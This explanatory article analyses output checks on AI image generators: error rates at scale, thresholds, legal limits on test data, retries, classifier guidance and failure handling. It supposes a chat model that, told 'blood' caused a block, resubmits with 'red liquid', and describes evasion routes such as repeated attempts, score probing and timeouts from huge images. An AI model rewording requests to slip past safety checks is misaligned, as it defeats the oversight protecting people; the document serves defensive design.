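Tests of complete products go out of date in the same way. In October 2026, White Circle reported that some newer image models from OpenAI and Google failed its tests more often than their predecessors, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*. The result doesn't show whether the output checks got worse, because the image models had changed too. The tests also didn't cover Images 2.6, which OpenAI released on November 4, according to PCQuest's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 tackles a major frustration with AI image editing*.

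### What the pixels do not show

Even a carefully labelled test can leave out some of the worst violations, because people who see only the picture can't recognise them either.

An output classifier that sees only the picture can't tell whether the person in it consented. Suppose a woman uploads a photo of herself and asks for a picture of herself in a bikini, and then her former boyfriend uploads the same photo and gets an identical picture. A policy may allow the first and forbid the second, but the classifier will give both the same score, so it must misclassify one of them. This error won't appear in the results if the testers label the pictures without knowing who requested them. A proper test would give the check the same picture with each request history and count how often it gets both cases right.

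Giakoumoglou and colleagues found that all three tools had failed to flag some sexual images that resembled real people. A classifier can compare a face with a list of public figures, but a classmate or a neighbour won't be on the list. An image model may also invent a face that happens to look like somebody. An uploaded photo is better evidence that the picture may show a real person, so testers should report results for edited photos separately from those for new pictures.

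A person invented by the image model has no real age, so the policy has to go by how old the person looks. For an edited photo of a real person, the real age matters, but it can be hard to judge because an adult can look 16 and a teenager can look 20. Testers should ask several labellers to estimate the age, and should publish how much the estimates differ. The policy also needs a rule for doubtful cases, such as treating the person as a child if any labeller would.

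An image classifier cannot tell from a realistic picture of a politician in handcuffs whether the arrest happened. The provider knows that its image model made the picture, but a social network that receives it later may not, and software that detects generated images is unreliable. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, one detector recognised more than 81% of the pictures from two Stable Diffusion models as generated, but only 47.8% of those from Janus, a model that both reads and makes pictures.

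Training can improve these detectors. After the researchers trained another detector on pictures from all seven image models in the study, it recognised more than 90% of the pictures from each. But the training has to include unsafe content. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested a detector called SPAI, which on average rated safe generated pictures 87.6% likely to be generated and extreme ones only 79.9%. A version also trained on social media pictures, some of them explicit, rated the extreme ones 97.3% likely on average.

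Even a perfect detector of generated images couldn't show whether an event happened. A generated picture can illustrate a real event, and a genuine photo of an arrest can be from a different year or show a different person than claimed. To judge the claim, a reviewer needs the caption and reliable information about the event.

### Legal limits on test data

Testers need violating images to measure a miss rate, but the law in many countries forbids researchers to possess or make child sexual abuse material, even for a test. Friedrich and colleagues write that they could not legally train or evaluate their models on it. Qu and colleagues' ethics board approved their labelling work on the condition that it didn't expose anyone to such images, and *UnsafeBench* contains none. Neither study's results can therefore show how well any classifier detects this material.

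Generating the test images doesn't avoid the problem, because the law can cover generated images too. Watson reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that searches for this material, found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 that qualified as abuse material under UK law. That was about 40% more than in all of 2025.

Outsiders can still measure part of a detector's performance. They can measure its false-positive rate on lawful pictures that it might confuse with abuse, such as family photos from a beach. They can also test whether it recognises children in everyday scenes and, separately, whether it recognises nudity in pictures of adults. But a detector could pass both tests and still fail to recognise the two together, so these results can't replace a miss rate.

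Measuring that requires an organisation with legal permission to handle the material. The developer could give the detector to the organisation, which could run the test and publish only the counts, so nobody else would need to see the images. The counts should be separate for generated images and for different groups of children, since OpenAI's figures show that recall can vary widely between groups.

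In November 2025, the UK government proposed a law change to let authorised testers, such as AI developers and child protection organisations, check whether AI models can produce this material. The proposal was mainly about testing image generators. Anyone who wants to test a detector in the UK should first confirm whether the current rules allow it and who can get authorisation.

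## Setting the threshold and deciding what follows a block

At ChatGPT's scale, a check that wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable images would block about 30 million of them a week. Catching more violations usually means wrongly blocking more acceptable images, so a provider has to decide how many it is willing to block for each violating image it stops. It also has to decide what happens after an image is flagged. If the software keeps generating images until one passes, it can deliver more violating images than if it had refused.

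### Why a lower threshold blocks more acceptable images

Only a better classifier can lower both error rates at once, because changing the threshold doesn't change any scores. In the first section's example of a classifier that judges 1,000 images, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 blocks 69 more images, 6 violating and 63 acceptable. All 69 scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and any threshold in that range that blocks all 6 violating images also blocks some acceptable ones, unless the 6 have the highest scores.

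The best threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a wrong block:

total cost = M × misses + wrong blocks,

where M is the number of wrong blocks that would be as bad as one miss. It also depends on how rare violations are. Here is the same classifier with 100 violating images in a small group and in a large one:

| Threshold | Violating images missed | Wrong blocks among 1,000 images | Wrong blocks among 1,000,000 images |
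|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 90 | 99,990 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 27 | 29,997 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 9 | 9,999 |

In the small group, a threshold of 0.3 is better than 0.5 if one miss is worse than 10.5 wrong blocks. In the large group, 0.3 is better only if one miss is worse than about 11,700 wrong blocks. A threshold that looks sensible on a test set with many violations can therefore be much too low for ordinary use.

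It makes sense to set a separate threshold for each category, because a provider may well accept 11,700 wrong blocks to stop one sexual image of a child, but probably not to stop one image of an unlicensed cartoon character. Developers can do this with OpenAI's Moderation API, which returns a score for each category as well as a yes-or-no flag, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026).

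A score is also not the probability that an image is violating. Suppose half of the training pictures were violating, and nine out of ten pictures with a score of about 0.9 really were. The odds at that score are 9 to 1. If only one image in 10,000 is violating in ordinary use, the odds become

9 × (1 / 9,999) ≈ 0.0009,

so fewer than one in a thousand images with that score would break the rules.

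OpenAI often starts with stricter policies when it releases a model, then adjusts them as it learns more about the risks (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Developers who use its image models can choose between standard filtering and a less restrictive setting called "low".

The "low" setting doesn't prevent every wrong block. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes requesting a picture of a TV aerobics show with two hosts in goth makeup and leotards. The output check blocked the picture as sexual, but ChatGPT drew one from the same text. The two systems may have drawn different pictures, so this doesn't prove that ChatGPT's check is more lenient.

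### What safer results cost in GPT-4o's tests

A provider can also make a system stricter by adding another check. For the GPT-4o image generator, OpenAI measured the system in March 2025 with prompt and output blocking alone, then with chat model refusals as well:

| Test prompts | Safe results without refusals | Safe results with refusals | Acceptable requests served without refusals | Acceptable requests served with refusals |
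|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers' attacks | 95.5% | 97.1% | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Attacks written by software | 96.9% | 97.5% | 89.9% | 83.0% |
| Realistic prompts | 92.9% | 93.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

On the outside testers' prompts, refusals removed about a third of the unsafe results but more than doubled the share of acceptable requests that the system turned away. The trade-off was even worse on the prompts written by software, where refusals reduced unsafe results by 0.6 percentage points and turned away another 6.9% of the acceptable requests.

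The effect of refusals also depends on the topic. For erotic content in the outside testers' set, refusals cut unsafe results from 2.9% to 2.1% and lowered the share of acceptable requests served from 91.2% to 88.4%. For violent, abusive or hateful images, they cut unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8%, but the system then turned away one in five acceptable requests. OpenAI says it is hard to draw the line between harmful gore and violence in a documentary, or between bullying and jokes about oneself. So many acceptable images in such a category resemble harmful ones that a check has to be very strict to stop the harmful ones.

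The realistic prompts had the lowest share of safe results, presumably because risky requests are much more common in that set than in ordinary traffic. OpenAI describes the set as representative of real use, but also says that it includes examples from across the company's safety categories. The 7% unsafe rate therefore probably doesn't apply to everyday use, where it would mean more than 200 million unsafe images out of 3 billion a week. The small effect of refusals on this set is still encouraging, because it suggests that most people would rarely notice them.

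### Deliberate caution with photos of children

OpenAI accepted many false positives in one part of the same system. At launch, it didn't let users edit realistic photos of children, so it needed a classifier to recognise them among uploaded pictures. The classifier labelled each picture as showing no realistic person, a realistic adult or a realistic child. If a photo showed both an adult and a child, the correct label was "child". OpenAI tuned the classifier to choose "child" in doubtful cases.

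In a test with almost 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the children but only 77.6% of the adults. The published figures give a rough idea of what happened to the other adults:

- There were 919 photos of adults, so the classifier gave about 206 of them a wrong label.
- It recognised 99% of the 2,033 photos of adults or children as showing a realistic person, so it labelled only about 20 of them as having no realistic person.
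- At least 186 adults must therefore have received the label "child".

That is about a fifth of the adults in the test. In the product, they would have been unable to edit their own photos. The classifier still failed to recognise about 33 of the 1,113 children.

This seems a reasonable choice if a wrong label only stops an adult from editing a photo, while a miss could let someone sexualise a picture of a real child. But OpenAI doesn't report results for a less cautious setting, so outsiders can't tell how many more children the cautious setting protected. The share of adults who lose access could also be lower in everyday use if the test included unusually many young-looking adults.

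### The same error rates with billions of images

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that people were creating more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT and its developer interface. The following hypothetical calculation assumes that one image in 10,000 violates the policy, and that the output check misses 12.7% of violations, as it did in OpenAI's April test of Images 2.0, and wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable images.

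- Violating images: 3 billion / 10,000 = 300,000
- Violating images let through: 300,000 × 12.7% ≈ 38,000
- Acceptable images blocked: 2,999,700,000 × 1% ≈ 30 million

The check would block about 262,000 violating images, but fewer than one in a hundred of its blocks would be correct. The base rate, the share of all images that are violating, is so low that even a small error rate on acceptable images produces far more wrong blocks than there are violations. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be below 0.009%.

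The 1% and one-in-10,000 figures do not come from OpenAI. The documents for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 give no false-positive rate.

A second check can reduce the wrong blocks. OpenAI uses this approach in areas such as biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers with high recall select content for a slower reasoning model to review. Suppose the first classifier catches 98% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable images. The reviewer then sees only those images, catches 90% of the violating ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

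- Violating images let through: 300,000 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.90) ≈ 35,000
- Acceptable images blocked: 30 million × 2% = 600,000

The system would miss slightly fewer violations than the single check and make one-fiftieth as many wrong blocks. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because an acceptable image that the first classifier wrongly flags is likely to be harder for the reviewer too. If either flag were enough to block an image, as in OpenAI's tests of its prompt and image checks, a second check would reduce misses but add wrong blocks.

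More reviewing takes more computation. OpenAI says safety reasoning has accounted for as much as 16% of total compute in some of its launches.

### Why repeated attempts matter

A low miss rate gives less protection against someone who keeps trying. With OpenAI's prompt and image checks together, the miss rate for Images 2.0 in standard mode was 3.9%. If a user's requests would lead to ten violating images, and the checks miss each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is

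1 − (1 − 0.039)¹⁰ ≈ 33%.

After 18 such images, it is slightly more than half.

The 33% figure assumes that misses are independent, and the true chance could be lower or higher. Ten pictures from the same prompt tend to look alike, so the checks may catch all ten or miss all ten. If they always did one or the other, the chance of at least one miss would stay at the single-picture rate of 3.9%. But users can also learn from each block and change their wording, which could push the chance well above 33%.

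A system that judges every request separately can't detect this. It should count each user's blocks and respond to a pattern, because so many blocks may be mistakes that a single one is weak evidence against a user. Developers can send OpenAI a safety identifier with each request, such as a hashed username, so that OpenAI can connect one person's requests without learning who that person is. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which covers its developer interface in general, lists delayed streaming as a first, milder response to potential abuse. OpenAI also suspends some accounts when it detects continuing misuse.

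Repetition increases false positives too. If a product discards a whole batch when the check flags any of its six pictures, a 1% false-positive rate becomes

1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%

for the batch, assuming independent errors. An animated GIF from Images 2.6 can have 16 frames, which would give about 15% if the software checked each frame separately. Frames of one GIF look alike, so the real figure should be lower.

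The developer who asked for the aerobics show requested six pictures and received only an error. All six may have violated OpenAI's policy, or the software may have withheld all of them because of one. The developer says that at other times the software returns fewer pictures than requested, without an explanation. A product should deliver the pictures that passed and tell the user how many it withheld.

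### Blocking or drawing again

Blocking is the simplest response to a flag. It takes no further computation and avoids the risk that a second attempt also produces a violation. But a user who innocently asked for a picture of a picnic can get nothing because the image model drew a nearly naked man.

Drawing again from the same prompt would often help this person, since the result changes with the random starting point. For a prompt that usually produces violations, it is dangerous. Suppose the software keeps drawing until a picture passes. Then the share of delivered pictures that violate the policy is

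v × m / (v × m + (1 − v)(1 − f)),

where v is the share of pictures from this prompt that violate the policy, m is the miss rate and f is the false-positive rate. With m = 12.7% and f = 1%:

| Violating pictures from the prompt | Violating picture delivered if the software blocks after one attempt | Violating picture delivered if it draws until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.13% of requests | 0.13% of requests |
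| 50% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| 90% | 11.4% | 54% |

Retrying hardly affects the risk for an innocent prompt. For the worst prompt in the table, it makes a violating delivery almost five times as likely, because the software keeps discarding pictures until the check passes a violating one or the image model produces an acceptable one. Even a single retry raises the probability of a violating delivery from 11.4% to about 20%. This calculation also assumes independent errors.

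OpenAI advises developers not to retry a blocked image request automatically unless they change the prompt or the input images. A developer who wants to retry should allow only one more attempt, and only when the request looks harmless.

### How DALL·E 3 steered a second attempt

When DALL·E 3's output classifier detected racy content, OpenAI's software sent the prompt back to the image model with a special flag. The flag made the model use the classifier while drawing a second picture, to steer away from images that might trigger it.

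OpenAI based this on a technique called classifier guidance. At each step of the drawing, the software can calculate which small changes to the half-finished picture would lower the classifier's score. It then adds a shift in that direction to the model's usual step. In a basic version, the shift is

s × ∇ log(1 − p),

where p is the classifier's score for racy content, s sets the strength, and ∇ stands for the direction in which the value after it rises fastest. If the classifier turns a weighted sum z into a score with the usual S-shaped formula, this is the same as

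−s × p × ∇z.

The shift is therefore strong when the score is high and weakens as the picture becomes more acceptable. At a score of 0.85, the shift is 17 times as strong as at 0.05, if ∇z is equally large in both cases. OpenAI hasn't published its formula, so its details may differ. The classifier also has to give useful scores for unfinished pictures, or the shifts will point in the wrong direction.

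OpenAI found that this could nudge borderline pictures toward more appropriate ones. With the launch version of DALL·E 3, the rate of racy or borderline pictures dropped to 0.7% on a set of leading prompts, which are harmless but could tempt the image model into drawing something suggestive. (OpenAI's 0.7% for public figures comes from a different test.)

The result is promising, but it doesn't show how much the guided attempts helped, because OpenAI gives no starting rate for this test and the launch version also had other safeguards. OpenAI also used output classifiers to evaluate finished pictures. If the same classifier steered the drawing and judged the result, the picture could have changed in a way that lowered the score without removing what people would object to. Human labels or an unrelated classifier would give a better test.

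The method requires a second round of image generation and access to the internals of a diffusion model. The resulting picture may also differ from what the user requested, which is fine for the picnic but could be confusing in a medical drawing. OpenAI was still experimenting with the thresholds in 2023 because it didn't want the mitigation to reduce picture quality.

Some systems change the prompt before generating a picture, to make the result safer. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* describes Google's Nano Banana Pro as doing this, while another image model, Seedream 4.5, tends either to block a request or to let a highly toxic picture through. On the same test, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. The models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that changing prompts helps. Neither model did well enough to go without an output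 check.

### Sending flagged images to people

A person can correct a wrong block, but people can't review every flag at this scale. In the hypothetical week, a single check would flag about 30 million images. Reviewing them at ten seconds each would take about 84,000 hours, or the full working week of 2,100 people. More than 99% of the flagged images would be acceptable, and users would have to wait for an answer.

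OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends human oversight along with moderation. For images, reviewers are probably most useful for appeals, serious cases and random samples. A sample of blocked images shows how many blocks were mistakes, and a sample of delivered images can reveal violations the check missed. Scores can help decide which images reviewers see first. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* mentions a Google service that prioritizes images and videos for review in this way.

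Suspected child sexual abuse material needs a procedure separate from the ordinary review queue. OpenAI tells developers never to submit known material of this kind, and not to send suspected material to its general moderation model. Approved organisations can use a separate classifier. A developer should have a legally approved process for access, storage and reporting before the first case arrives.

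### Telling the chat model what happened

If the chat model gets no notice of a block, it may write "Here is your picture" above an empty space. The tool result should at least indicate that no picture was delivered. Distinguishing a policy block from a technical failure also helps keep the chat model from accusing the user of breaking a rule when the cause was a server outage.

OpenAI's error gives developers the stage of the block and can include broad categories such as harassment or violence, but not the classifiers' internal labels or scores. OpenAI recommends keeping the main message to users generic and using the details for logs, support and light hints. For a harassment block, its sample code suggests removing abusive language and focusing on neutral visual details.

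More detail about why an image was blocked helps honest users fix a request, but it also helps attackers. With exact scores, an attacker could make small changes and keep those that lower the score. A chat model instructed to satisfy the user can cause the same problem. If it is told that "blood" led to a block, it may request the picture again with "red liquid" instead.

After a block, the chat model should get the broad reason and be able to suggest a different picture, but other software should limit the number of new attempts. That software should also remove the blocked picture from the context and from the files available for editing. Otherwise, a later request to "make the last picture brighter" could bring it back.

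### Previews before the final check

OpenAI's image tool can send one to three partial previews, and a block does little good if the user has already seen the picture in one of them. Complex prompts can take up to two minutes, and previews make the wait feel shorter. Developers have to request the previews, each of which adds 100 output tokens, or about 0.3 cents at the price for Images 2.6. OpenAI doesn't offer them for GIFs or SVG files.

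xAI's tool sends no partial pictures. A program can follow its progress through messages such as "generating" and "completed", then receives the finished image.

OpenAI doesn't clearly say whether it reviews the previews. Its developer guide says that all generated images go through a filter, but doesn't mention partial images there. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 say that the safety model checks the "final output image" before the user sees it. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says that, for image generation, OpenAI's internal safety model performs "step-wise evaluations of outputs" in real time, which could include the previews or could mean several checks on finished pictures.

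Developers can search their own logs for requests blocked at the output stage and count how many had already produced a partial picture. If any had, users could have seen part of a picture that OpenAI later blocked. If none had, among hundreds of blocked requests that asked for previews, a check probably holds the previews back, though OpenAI could change this at any time.

The safest choice is to set the number of partial pictures to zero and show a progress bar. A developer who wants previews can check each one before showing it, but ordinary classifiers may work badly on unfinished pictures, as Yang and colleagues found in *FlowGuard*. The final picture still needs its own check, because the image model may add the violating part after a clean preview.

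### What to do when the check fails

Sometimes the check returns no verdict because it takes too long, crashes or receives a file it can't read. The developer then has to choose whether to deliver the picture anyway (failing open) or withhold it (failing closed).

In the hypothetical week, suppose the output check gives no verdict for 0.1% of images. Failing open would deliver 3 million unchecked images. If failures happen at random, about 300 of these would be violating, far fewer than the 38,000 that the check misses anyway. But someone who discovers that a huge image with a lot of small text makes the reviewer time out can use this to get past it every time. Failing closed would delay 3 million mostly harmless pictures, but most of them can still reach their users once the check works again.

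These rules follow from that choice:

1. **Deliver nothing without a valid verdict.** Keep the picture in private storage, without a working public link, until the check has approved it. An empty answer, a refusal or a reply in the wrong format doesn't count as approval.

2. **Repeat the check, not the drawing.** After a timeout, send the same picture to the check again, with a longer pause before each attempt. OpenAI recommends such pauses for temporary server failures and rate limits. After a fixed number of attempts, use a backup check that has passed the same tests, or tell the user that the picture isn't available.

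3. **Don't repeat the check to overturn a block.** Suppose a reviewer catches 87.3% of violating images and makes independent errors each time. If one approval out of three is enough, the chance of letting a violating image through rises from 12.7% to 1 − 0.873³, or 33%. An appeal should go to a person or a different, better check.

4. **Test the largest files.** OpenAI's moderation service accepts images of up to 20 MB, but its newer image models can make pictures with 8.3 million pixels. Without compression, that is about 25 MB of color values, so a detailed PNG could exceed the limit. The software can check a compressed copy, as long as small text stays readable, and must not skip the check because the file is too big.

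5. **Look for silent failures.** A broken check can approve everything without an error message, for example if it receives the picture as text. Regularly send it lawful test images that it should block and others that it should allow. Also watch the share of images that it flags, because a sudden drop may mean that the check has stopped working.

6. **Decide in advance who can switch off the check.** During a long outage, a company will be under pressure to let pictures through. It can pause image generation or limit it to pictures that pass a stricter backup check. If it does deliver unchecked pictures, it should record which ones, so that it can check them later and remove the violating ones from its own storage.

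OpenAI sometimes runs its safety model asynchronously, so the user doesn't wait for the verdict but OpenAI can still intervene later. This can work for a long text conversation that the company can interrupt, but the user may have saved a copy of a picture before the verdict arrives.
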